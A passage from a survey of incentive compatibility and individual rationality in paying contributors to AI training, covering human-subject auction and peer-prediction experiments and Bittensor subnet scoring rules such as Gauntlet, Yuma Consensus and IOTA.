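To make the shares vary less, Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026), in *FedRandom*, choose a combining rule at random in each round and average the shares over 30 complete training runs. This reduced the standard deviation of the shares at least fourfold compared with using eight fixed rules. But averaging does not remove errors that occur in every run. In one test with three clients and nearly equal amounts of data, the least accurate share was still off by an average of 26.7 percentage points, compared with 27.5 for the fixed rules. An error of that size would turn a one-third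 share into 60% or 7%.

*f-INE* (2025) aims to stabilise scores for individual training examples. Across three training runs, its scores varied 64% less on average than those from an earlier method, LESS.

If noise can make each payment wrong by up to $\delta$, a scheme that is IR and IC with exact scores may satisfy both properties only approximately. An honest contributor may receive $\delta$ too little, so IR can fail by that amount. A liar may also receive $\delta$ too much, so lying can gain up to $2\delta$ over honesty. Honesty remains the best strategy if it would beat every lie by more than $2\delta$ with exact scores.

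If the errors average zero whatever a contributor submits, both conditions still hold on average. Averaging does not help if the same error recurs in every run.

### Refuting and supporting a guarantee

A simulation that satisfies the assumptions behind a claim of dominant-strategy IC can refute it by finding one lie that benefits the contributor, even if better lies exist. If lying helps only because the scores are noisy, a theorem about exact scores may still be true, but the scheme that uses the noisy scores is not IC. One case of an honest contributor who would have done better alone is enough to refute ex post IR, but refuting ex ante or interim IR requires enough runs to estimate an average.

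Failing to find a profitable lie is much weaker evidence than finding one. The tests of correlated agreement for model updates found none, but they tried only a short list of scripted strategies. Researchers could provide stronger evidence by letting one simulated contributor search for its best lie and repeating the search with different settings.

To test individual rationality, simulations could report the cost at which contributors would start to leave, instead of assuming one cost and counting who stays. A hospital could then compare that figure with its own costs, which the simulation cannot supply.

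## Experiments with human participants

Proofs of incentive compatibility assume that contributors work out which strategy is best for them and then follow it. In laboratory experiments, people often fail to do so.

### Overbidding when honesty pays best

Much of the evidence comes from the second-price auction, which works like the labelling auction with threshold payments except that participants bid to buy rather than to sell. The highest bidder wins the prize but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values the prize at $10 gains nothing by bidding $12 instead of $10. The higher bid changes the outcome only if the best rival bid is between $10 and $12, and the winner then pays more than the prize is worth to them.

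*Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) compared the second-price sealed-bid auction with a clock auction, in which the price rises steadily and bidders drop out until one is left. In both, bidders do best to bid up to their own value, so prices should be the same. Prices matched the theory in the clock auction after a brief learning period, but stayed above it in the sealed-bid auction. *Bidder Behaviour in First-, Second- and Third-Price Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1993) found that 62% of bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's value, 30% were within five cents of it and 8% were below.

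EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*, a teaching summary, attributes overbidding in sealed-bid second-price auctions to the illusion that a higher bid improves the chance of winning at no real cost, since another bidder's bid sets the price. Overbidders usually still make a profit, so they get little sign that they are making a mistake. In an English clock auction, they can see when the price has passed their value.

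Practice with sealed bids does not stop people from overbidding. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions* re-examined Kagel and Levin's data and found that people overbid just as often in later rounds, although their bids became more alike and the prize went more often to the bidder who valued it most. Practice in English (ascending) auctions helps more. According to *Dominant Strategy Adoption, Efficiency, and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules*, people with this experience moved towards bidding their true values when they switched to sealed bids.

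In the labelling auction, the equivalent mistake is to bid below cost, which can make a firm win at a loss. The auction's individual rationality guarantee applies only to firms that bid honestly.

### Obviously strategy-proof rules

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains why the clock auction is easier. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the first point where a participant could depart from it, the worst outcome from following it is at least as good as the best outcome from departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has such a strategy.

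In a clock auction for the labelling firms, the price would start high and fall until only two firms were still willing to work. A firm with a cost of 5 gets nothing if it leaves when the price is 9, and it cannot lose by staying until the price reaches 5. If the price falls to 4, it loses at least 1 by staying. At each moment the firm only has to compare the price with its cost. The firm with a cost of 8 drops out at 8, so the two remaining firms receive 8 each, as they did with sealed bids.

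Sealed bids fail Li's test because a firm that bids 4 instead of 5 might win and receive 8, while an honest bid of 5 might lose. To see that honesty is still better, the firm has to compare the two bids for each possible set of rival bids, which many people find hard.

Firms also need less trust in the coordinator with a clock auction. With sealed bids, a dishonest coordinator could read the winning bids and invent a losing bid just above them to reduce the payment. Firms that feared this would overstate their costs. Li proves that the obviously strategy-proof outcomes are exactly those a coordinator can support with promises that each participant can check from its own observations.

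However, few rules are obviously strategy-proof. Li proves that when each participant has one private number and is either selected or not, every such rule is essentially a clock auction. A clock auction suits a firm selling one batch of labels, but the result doesn't show how to design schemes in which contributors submit whole datasets.

Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. They received $20 for taking part and earned $37.54 on average in a 90-minute session. Each group played ten rounds of either a sealed-bid or a clock auction, then ten rounds of an unfamiliar version with a random mark-up. Finally, the students chose among four cash prizes in order of priority, either by submitting ranked lists or by picking in turn.

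| Task | Rounds | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with mark-up | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Auction with mark-up | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Choosing prizes | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Choosing prizes | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The auction rows give the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, and the prize rows give the share of games whose outcome differed from the one honest play would have produced. The auction errors are large relative to the profit an honest winner could expect, which was only about $4. In the prize game, 29% of the ranked lists put the prizes in the wrong order, even though the only task was to rank sums of money from largest to smallest.

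Higher stakes made little difference. Li ran the prize game once with 404 new participants and prizes twelve times as large. The outcome was wrong in 40% of games when participants submitted lists and 8% when they took turns.

It is less clear whether obviousness itself explains the improvement. A later replication in Berlin, with 66 to 72 participants per format, added an auction in which people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock reveal the result. After the first few rounds, watching the clock accounted for about half of the total reduction in errors, and seeing rivals drop out while bidding accounted for almost 40%. Bidding live, which is what makes the strategy obvious in Li's sense, accounted for only 12%, which was not statistically significant. Live bidding did help in the first round of the standard auctions. A coordinator who has to collect sealed bids may therefore get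 much of the benefit by showing contributors how the price was reached.

### Explaining the payment rule

Some schemes pay contributors for stating probabilities, for example that a scan shows a tumour. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a widely used payment rule for such reports, the binarized scoring rule. The participant states a probability $q$ that an urn is red, and wins $8 with probability

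$$1-(1-q)^2 \text{ if the urn is red, and } 1-q^2 \text{ if it is blue.}$$

If the true probability is $p$, reporting $q$ instead of $p$ lowers the chance of winning by $(p-q)^2$, so honesty is best for anyone who wants to maximise that chance, whatever their attitude to risk. With $p = 0.8$, an honest report wins 84% of the time and a report of 0.7 wins 83%.

Danz and colleagues ran their experiment with Pittsburgh undergraduates, about 60 per version, who earned $20.08 on average for 71 minutes. They told participants the true probability in advance, so an honest participant only had to repeat it. They also told everyone that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. The versions differed in how much participants learned about the payments.

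| What participants learned | False reports, all cases | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Feedback after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Feedback after each round: last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% |

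Showing people the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Half of the participants who saw no figures were honest in every round, compared with 15% of those who saw the chances of winning.

The false reports of people who saw the figures tended towards 50%. Changing a report from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. That can look like a good trade, although it lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, worth eight cents. The calculator helped some participants combine the two chances, but they still reported falsely more often than people who had seen no figures.

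Danz and colleagues propose that a rule should also be incentive compatible in practice, which they call behavioural incentive compatibility. They set two minimum conditions, and the binarized scoring rule failed both. The first is that information about the incentives should make people more honest. The second is that most people who choose directly among the possible rewards should pick the one that is best in theory.

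Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This supports the original calculations but adds no evidence from new participants. In a wider review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular ways of paying for stated beliefs discourage honesty.

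Despite these results, coordinators have reason to keep paying for accuracy. The 2022 paper also cites several experiments in which people reported more accurately with rewards than without, and more accurately still when the reward rule was incentive compatible in theory. But a coordinator may get better reports by truthfully telling contributors that honesty pays best, without showing them the formula. This would be difficult in an open network, where contributors can read the code that calculates their rewards.

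### Peer prediction with online workers

Peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports relate to others', poses a different problem because honesty is only one of several equilibria. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested which equilibrium people reach. Its main experiment had 1,988 players, all US workers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

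In the game, a group of children visits one of two houses, chosen with equal probability. One gives out 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, and the other gives out 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. Each player secretly receives one sweet and then claims it was one of the two kinds, whether or not this is true. The payment depends on the player's own claim and those of other players. Players could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier claims. They earned $1 plus their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50.

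| Payment rule | Reward if all are honest | Reward for coordinating without information | Games that ended in such coordination | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreeing on M&M's pays most | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | about 46% on M&M's | at most 5% |
| 2. Agreeing on either pays the same | 0.98 | 1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3. Three must agree and one must differ | 0.90 | 1.50 for three, 0.90 for one | under 5% | 0 |
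| 4. Unanimous claims pay little | 0.50 | 0.15 | under 2% | 0 |

Players under the second rule could not discuss which sweet to choose, but they could coordinate on gummy bears, which made up 55% of the sweets overall. The third and fourth rules made coordination difficult or unprofitable but did not produce honest groups either. More than half of the players under the third rule made nearly random claims.

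A fifth group received a flat $0.90 per round, and two-thirds of its members were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honest reporting takes about as much effort as strategic reporting.

That condition limits what the experiment shows about labelling. Telling the truth about a sweet takes no effort, but inspecting a scan does, and a flat fee gives a labeller no reason to inspect it. The players on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the payment rule may not be the only cause of the difference in honesty. The tutorial presented false claims as acceptable. The rules in the experiment also predate correlated agreement, a mechanism under which always giving the same report earns nothing.

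Other uses of peer-based rewards have gone better. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by John and colleagues, who asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. The researchers promised some respondents a donation to a charity of their choice and set its size with the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than other respondents predicted. These respondents admitted to more such practices than a control group. Nobody could check the answers, but people have little reason to confess to things they haven't done.

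Shaw, Horton and Chen tested various incentives on Mechanical Turk workers who were analysing website content. They reported in 2011 that workers answered more accurately when a financial reward was combined with a prompt to think about how others would respond, while most other incentives had weak effects. Gao and colleagues note that one of the incentives used a description of the truth serum, but that the study did not evaluate the serum itself. The improvement may therefore have come from making people think longer about the question.

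Faltings lists other successes in practical tasks. In the ESP game, two strangers earned points by typing the same word for an image, and their answers supplied labels for early computer vision systems. A "taboo" list stopped players from relying on overly general words. Later schemes that give larger rewards for agreement on rarer answers have worked for labelling data and improved students' grading of each other's work. Faltings nevertheless calls the lack of empirical evaluation the field's main weakness.

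### Labels copied from language models

Labellers can now coordinate without agreeing on a constant answer in advance, because they can all ask the same language model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers who summarised medical abstracts for them had used a language model. In a follow-up experiment, asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to copy and paste roughly halved the rate. The model-written summaries were good but resembled each other.

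Peer-based payments reward that resemblance instead of detecting it. In the earlier circuit-board example, inspectors earned 0.42 points per board by copying the same classifier and 0.22 by working honestly.

Faltings describes the general problem as one of cheap signals, and cites work arguing that a coordinator has to check some answers against the truth. Suppose honest inspectors mislabel 10% of boards, the classifier mislabels 30%, and an inspector who copies the classifier gains 0.20 points per board. If the coordinator checks one board in ten and deducts 10 points per error found, an honest inspector loses 0.10 points per board on average and a copier loses 0.30. The difference just cancels the gain from copying, but doesn't offset the effort the copier saves. The honest inspector's average score also falls from 0.22 to 0.12, so the coordinator would have to pay more per point to keep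 participation individually rational.

The remedy depends on the inspectors being more accurate than the model. If the model is more accurate, checking answers against the truth also rewards people for copying the model. A coordinator who only wants accurate labels may not mind, but could get them more cheaply by running the model directly. A coordinator who wants independent human judgement would have to monitor how people work as well as what they submit.

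### What people ask to be paid

These experiments provide little evidence about individual rationality, because the organisers made sure nobody could lose money, whereas real contributors bear their own losses. Li's students kept their $20 even if their auction losses exceeded their profits, and Gao and colleagues paid at least $1.10 to everyone who finished.

In a pilot by Gao and colleagues, workers had to wait in a virtual lobby until enough players arrived, and some stopped paying attention or lost their connection. The researchers solved this by recruiting people in advance, paying them $0.10 to agree to be contacted, and inviting them by email. Payment formulas tend to leave out unpaid waiting, but a labeller deciding whether to join has to count it as well as the work itself.

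In 2010, Horton and Chilton lowered the pay for tasks on Mechanical Turk until workers stopped, and estimated that the median worker would accept no less than $1.38 an hour. At that wage, a 10% rise would have attracted only about 4% more workers. The distribution of workers' minimum wages had a long upper tail, unlike the evenly spread costs that many simulations assume, so a payment that is enough for the typical worker can be far too low for others. Some workers also stopped once they had earned a round sum, which a model with a fixed cost per task does not predict.

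People's asking price for personal data is even less stable. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave shoppers one of two gift cards and offered to exchange it for the other. One card was worth $10 and anonymous, while the other was worth $12 but linked purchases to the shopper's name. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52% kept it, but only 10% of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. The same $2 payment would therefore satisfy individual rationality for about half of people who start with their privacy protected and for most of those who start without it.

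### From students to firms and software

A hospital or a computing firm has more at stake than a student and can hire an expert. Li accepts that obvious strategy-proofness may be too strict a standard when participants are expert strategists and a trusted third party audits the rules.

However, people do not always make good decisions when the stakes are high. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) reviews evidence from several countries on deferred acceptance, a procedure that matches applicants to places and makes honest ranking a dominant strategy for them. A substantial percentage of participants still misreported their preferences, especially those with lower cognitive ability and those who expected stronger competition.

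Expertise should help most where dishonesty loses money. Overbidders do lose money, so an adviser or a program could correct them. But in the sweets game, players under the first payment rule earned an average of $1.13 per round, more than the $0.91 that honest groups could expect. Professionals would presumably find this more profitable strategy faster.

Peer prediction could work well or badly with software agents. Faltings cites a 2022 proof that a family of learning algorithms will learn to report truthfully under correlated agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on tasks for which reliable supervision is scarce. Their method is meant to reward honest, informative answers over deceptive ones. But agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and peer prediction rewards shared mistakes as much as shared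 knowledge.

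## Payments in open training runs on the Bittensor network

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays tokens to anyone who does useful AI work. It is divided into subnets, which are separate markets for tasks such as training language models or generating images. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, meaning the tokens that it and its backers have locked up. The network creates new tokens and pays them to miners who score well and to validators whose scores agree with those of other validators.

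Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counted 128 active subnets in March 2026. Together they received about $1.2 million a day in TAO, the network's main token. Miners get 41% of a subnet's rewards, validators get 41%, and the subnet's owner gets 18%. (Maymin co-owns a project on the network.)

Miners are the contributors, and three parties share the coordinator's role. Each subnet's owner writes the scoring rules, validators apply them, and the network's software makes the payments. *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms*, Bittensor's official guide for subnet owners, makes owners responsible for preventing exploits, so the network does not guarantee that any subnet is incentive compatible.

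The software combines validators' scores with a rule called Yuma Consensus, which caps each miner's score at the highest level supported by validators with a majority of the stake. Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.60. Validators with 65% of the stake support a score of at least 0.30, but only the third validator, with 25%, supports a higher one, so the software cuts that validator's score to 0.30. This stops a validator with a small stake from enriching a friend, but a validator with more than half of the stake sets the ceiling for every miner.

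### How Gauntlet scores an update

Miners on a subnet called Templar train a single language model together. Lidin and colleagues designed the subnet's scoring rule, Gauntlet, in 2025. Miners may use more data than the standard script does or change their training settings, and the validator judges whether the result helps.

In each round, every miner starts from the same model, trains it and uploads a proposed update. The validator measures the model's loss, a number that falls as its predictions improve, before and after applying the update:

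$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D).$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model, $\Delta$ is the update, $D$ is a random sample of training data, and $\beta$ controls how far the validator moves the model. Lidin and colleagues keep $\beta$ smaller than the step used in training because larger steps gave inconsistent rankings of miners.

These scores vary a lot from one round to the next, even for a miner that never changes its behaviour, and the validator has time to test only a few miners per round. It therefore ranks the tested miners against each other and updates a long-run rating for each, using a rating system designed for multiplayer games.

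A miner could still copy someone else's update, since all the updates are public. To expose this, the validator assigns each miner its own portion of data in every round and checks whether the update helps more on that portion than on random data. The running result is

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\times(\pm 1),$$

with +1 if the update helps more on the assigned data and −1 if it helps less. The constant $\gamma$ sets how slowly the result changes. If an honest miner passes 90% of these comparisons, its $\mu$ settles around 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A copier uploads an update that somebody else trained on different data, so it passes about half of them and its $\mu$ settles near zero.

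The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group of miners. It multiplies a miner's $\mu$ by 0.75 each time the miner uploads late, uploads nothing, uses the wrong format or works from a model more than about three updates out of step. Five failures in a row would cut $\mu$ to 24% of its starting value.

Finally, the validator multiplies each miner's rating by the miner's $\mu$, subtracts the lowest result in the group, squares each difference and pays miners in proportion to the squares. The ratings in this example are invented.

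| Miner | Rating | $\mu$ | Score | Share of pay | Share without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.8 | 24 | 47% | 40% |
| B | 25 | 0.8 | 20 | 32% | 33% |
| C | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 21% | 27% |
| D, who copies A | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying earns D nothing, but only because D has the lowest score. If a fifth miner had a score of −8, D would receive about 3% of the pay.

Subtracting the lowest score also affects honest miners. If D left, C would have the lowest score and earn nothing, however much its work had cost. C could restore its 21% by registering a second, idle identity with a score of zero. Since new miners start at zero, a large group probably already includes a zero score.

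Lidin and colleagues argue that the assigned data deter copying, but they did not simulate a copier. They simulated a standard miner, one that processed twice as much data, and one that had fallen three rounds behind. The ratings separated the three as intended. This supports the claim that effort raises a miner's rating, but the paper contains no theorem on incentive compatibility. It also does not address individual rationality, since its formulas leave out miners' costs.

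### Does squaring stop miners from splitting up?

Under the Shapley value, a copier can raise its pay by registering extra identities. Gauntlet squares scores to discourage this. Lidin and colleagues argue that someone with ten graphics processors should prefer to use all ten to produce one excellent update rather than register ten weaker miners.

Whether this is true depends on how quickly scores rise with computing power. Suppose that a miner with $n$ processors has a score of $n^a$, that the lowest score in the group is zero, and that the miner is a small part of the group. With one identity, its pay is proportional to $(10^a)^2 = 10^{2a}$. Ten identities with one processor each earn ten times 1. Splitting up therefore multiplies its pay by

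$$\frac{10}{10^{2a}} = 10^{1-2a}.$$

| $a$ | Pay from ten identities, compared with one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3.16 |

Squaring deters splitting only if $a$ exceeds 1/2, that is, if doubling a miner's computing power raises its score by more than 41%. Lidin and colleagues do not estimate $a$.

The real score depends on rank, so it does not follow such a curve. A miner that already beats all its rivals gains little from an eleventh processor, while one in a closely matched group may overtake many others with a small improvement. The incentive to split up can therefore change as other miners join and leave.

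A miner might also avoid the trade-off by training one update on the data assigned to all ten of its identities, then uploading ten slightly different copies. Each copy would keep the high rating that comes from using all ten processors, but $\mu$ would fall because each identity's assigned data would be a smaller part of the training. If $\mu$ would have been 0.8 with one identity, ten identities would earn more in total as long as $\mu$ stayed above about 0.25, which would require each copy to pass only 63% of the comparisons. Lidin and colleagues did not test this strategy, and registration costs might make it less profitable.

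### Two training runs

Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register. The validator tested five miners per round, and each update averaged the work of the 15 highest-scoring miners. The model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, 71.4% on PIQA and 59.2% on ARC-Easy, all standard tests. The researchers also trained a model of the same size conventionally, and it scored 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9%.

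The two runs may have used different amounts of data. The conventional run used 120 billion tokens (word fragments), while Lidin and colleagues estimate that miners in the open run processed between 100 and 200 billion. The open run improved faster in its first half, which they take as a sign that miners were processing extra data or tuning their settings to earn more.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger run on the same subnet, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each miner needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. This requirement limits splitting, because an operator with only eight processors cannot divide them between two identities, although an operator with 80 could still split them among as many as ten.

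The next table compares the model with two that other groups trained in ordinary data centres.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

The open run matched Llama 2, a model from 2023, not a current one. It still shows that a scoring rule can pick enough useful updates from strangers to train a large model. It is weaker evidence of incentive compatibility, because payments can be wrong without harming the model. A validator can keep a bad update out of the model and still pay the miner who sent it, and a miner can collect several payments for one good update.

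On average, 24.4 miners submitted updates in each round, and the run used updates from 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 registered identities contributed over the whole run. In their report on the 72-billion-parameter model, Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one participant to another. But one operator can hold several identities, so the number of separate operators could be below 70.

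Operators of such expensive machines who stayed presumably expected to do better than by renting them out, which is some evidence that taking part was individually rational for them. However, the researchers had to extend the training schedule because fewer miners took part than planned. They give no reason for the shortfall and publish no figures on what miners earned or spent.

### Stake, performance and reward

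The largest study of payments across the network is *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025). Lui and Sun collected 6,664,830 daily records from 64 subnets, covering 121,567 wallets between March 2023 and 12 February 2025. They calculated how strongly participants' rewards correlated with their stake and their performance. Both work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project.

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward | Stake and performance |
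|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 | about 0 |

Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards stake much more than quality. It rewards validators for stake by design, because the payment formula multiplies a validator's influence by its stake.

The figures for miners are harder to interpret. The correlation between miners' stake and their earnings cannot establish Lui and Sun's claim that stake drives earnings. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, a miner's pay depends on the validators' stake but not on its own. Causation may therefore run in the other direction, with successful miners earning more tokens and then staking them.

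Their measure of miners' performance also comes from the scoring system. It is a "trust" score that reflects how far validators agree about a miner. A miner that validators all consider mediocre could therefore have high trust and low pay even if the incentives work as intended. Testing whether the network rewards quality would require a measure that doesn't come from validators, such as a model's accuracy on a hidden test.

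Stake is concentrated by other measures too. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake, which is enough to control the ceiling on miners' scores.

Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, this would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. However, an owner could presumably avoid the cap by splitting tokens across several wallets, which the calculation does not account for.

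Lui and Sun's data end the day before a major change to the network. Since 13 February 2025, each subnet has had its own token, and investors' trades in these tokens have helped determine how much TAO each subnet receives. Maymin's data cover the next 13 months but concern the tokens' investment returns, so they don't show whether the correlations between stake, performance and reward have changed. Lui and Sun's study also predates the Covenant-72B run and covers many subnets with other scoring rules, so it doesn't test Gauntlet.

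### Validators who copy scores

Yuma Consensus pays validators for agreeing with each other, which creates the same problem as other peer-based payments. Validators can see each other's published scores, so they can copy them and avoid the expense of testing miners. A validator that submits the stake-weighted median of those scores will also match the consensus more closely than an honest one, whose own tests contain some random error. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers earned more per staked token this way than any single honest validator.

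*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the network's developer Opentensor, analyses as a game the practice of validators copying each other's scores. Under simplifying assumptions, a validator that knows the others' scores earns the most in a given round by reporting the consensus, even if its own evaluation differs. Honest scoring is therefore not incentive compatible as long as validators can see or predict the consensus.

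The proposed remedy is to hide scores temporarily. Each validator submits encrypted scores and reveals them later, so a copier has only old scores to copy. Suppose the correct scores switch at random between two patterns, and submitting the wrong pattern costs a validator 10. Old scores are wrong half the time, so copying loses 5 per round on average. Honest testing is better if it costs less than 5 per round.

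Opentensor's proof covers a case like this one, in which all the other validators are honest and see the same results. It shows that copying can be unprofitable in a single round, but not that it always is. The paper leaves open whether the proof can be extended to many rounds.

Opentensor's simulation is less encouraging. It added an artificial copier with 5% of the stake to historical data from 30 subnets and hid the scores for up to about a day. In 10 subnets, the copier still earned more per token than the median validator. In the other 20 it earned less, but always more than 82% of the median. Below that level, it would have earned more by delegating its tokens to another validator at an 18% commission. These comparisons also leave out the money the copier saved by not testing anything.

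Bittensor now hides scores by encrypting them automatically, but according to the official guide, updated in August 2026, this deters copying only if miners' rankings change while the scores are hidden. If the best miners stay the best, old scores remain accurate and copying them stays profitable. Subnets with stable, reliable miners therefore have the most trouble paying for honest validation.

In Gauntlet's first run, the validator with the largest stake chose which 15 updates went into the model. Miners therefore depended on its honesty, even if several other validators appeared to confirm its scores.

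### Paying for assigned work

Miners on another subnet used to train complete language models in isolation, and the miner with the best model took the whole reward. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme that replaced this contest and gives two reasons for the change. Every miner needed enough memory for an entire model, which limited the model's size, and the contest encouraged miners to keep their improvements to themselves. The runner-up also lost money, because it paid for training and earned nothing.

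IOTA gives each miner a few layers of one shared model. Miners earn a fixed score for each backward pass, the calculation of how a layer should change. Validators repeat part of the work of randomly chosen miners, who do not know when they are being checked, and compare the results. Scores expire after a set time. Because pay is proportional to work, a miner earns the same total whether it does the work under one identity or splits it equally among ten.

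Quinque and colleagues do not mention deposits, but the scheme may not need them, because a miner appears to earn scores only for periods that a validator has checked. If a checked period pays $R$, the chance of a check is $q$, and the work costs $c$, honest work earns $qR - c$ on average and skipping it earns nothing. Honest work is therefore better than skipping when $qR$ exceeds $c$, which is also the condition for joining to be worthwhile. If validators wrongly reject some honest work, both conditions become harder to meet by the same amount. In the earlier schemes with deposits, by contrast, a larger deposit could deter cheating but drive honest contributors away.

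This argument covers only miners who skip the work completely. Shortcuts that produce nearly correct results could still pass, because validators accept any result that is similar enough to their own. Quinque and colleagues say that fixed pay per pass removes the incentive to game the system, but they do not prove it. Their simulation of "incentive stability" measures how much scores fluctuate when validators check miners more or less often, and the simulated miners don't choose strategies.

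CLASP, a proposed method based on the Shapley value, compares the average loss on data that passed through each miner to find those who damage the model. The first release did not include it, and the only test was a simplified simulation of 25 miners in which saboteurs raised the loss by 10%. Honest miners in the same layer as a saboteur looked better than honest miners elsewhere, so if CLASP determined pay, a miner could earn more when another miner in its layer was dishonest.

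Another drawback of IOTA is that miners cannot experiment with better training methods, as they can under Gauntlet. Validators can repeat the work only if everyone does it in the same way.

### What joining is worth

None of these scoring rules adjusts pay to miners' costs. The miners in a subnet share a fixed pool of tokens, so whether joining is individually rational depends on how many others join. Suppose the pool is worth $20,000 a day and each miner spends $1,000 a day. With 16 equal miners, each gains $250 a day. With 20 they break even, and with 25 each loses $200. Some would leave until the rest could cover their costs, but those who had bought hardware might not recover its price.

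Miners receive the subnet's own token, which they can exchange for TAO through an automated pool. The pool keeps the product of its two holdings constant, so large sales lower the price. If a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 100,000 subnet tokens, the quoted price is 0.01 TAO per token, but a miner who sells 25,000 tokens receives 200 TAO instead of 250. A miner who joins because pay exceeds costs at the quoted price could therefore lose money.

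The size of the pool can also change after miners have joined. On 14 December 2025, a scheduled halving cut the network's output from 1 TAO every 12 seconds to 0.5. Weiss (2025) reports that the next halving is due in late 2029. Miners can plan for it in a way that they cannot for decisions by a subnet's owner and validators to withhold rewards.

A subnet burns, or withholds, rewards when its validators give scores to an identity that belongs to the subnet's owner. The software then keeps those tokens instead of paying them out. A November 2025 governance proposal listed by Alea Research (2025) reported 42 subnets with no burning and at least 24 that burned between 10% and 90% of miners' rewards. According to Bittensor's code of conduct, if validators with enough stake decide to burn rewards, the others must follow or lose pay.

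Templar burned half of its miners' rewards during the Covenant-72B run, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, an April 2026 article in the network's trade press. In the example above, burning half the rewards would reduce the number of miners who could break even from 20 to 10. After the run, Templar replaced shared training with a contest to write the most efficient training code. It burned at least 95% of the rewards and gave the rest to the winner, who earned about $5,000 a day.

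Burning makes sense for an owner who has no work to offer, and a miner who does no work loses nothing by going unpaid. The contest is riskier for miners, because nine out of ten entrants would receive nothing. If the ten were equally skilled, each would average $500 a day, so entering is worthwhile only for those who spend less than that.

Owners may also have a reason to burn too much. TAO Daily reports that Templar's leaders wanted to stop miners from selling their tokens between runs. Fewer sales support the token's price, which benefits every holder, including the owner. Bittensor's *Miner Burn*, by contrast, claims that a subnet gains nothing from withholding rewards.

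Since June 2026, the network has penalised burning. As Bittensor's *Emissions* explains, a subnet's share of new TAO is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{p_i(1-b_i)}{\sum_j p_j(1-b_j)},$$

where $p_i$ is the average price of its token and $b_i$ is the proportion of miners' rewards that it burned. If there were two subnets with equal prices and one burned half of its rewards, its share would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. If both burned half, neither share would change. The penalty also reaches the miners, because less TAO then flows into the pool where they sell their tokens.

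### Covenant AI's departure

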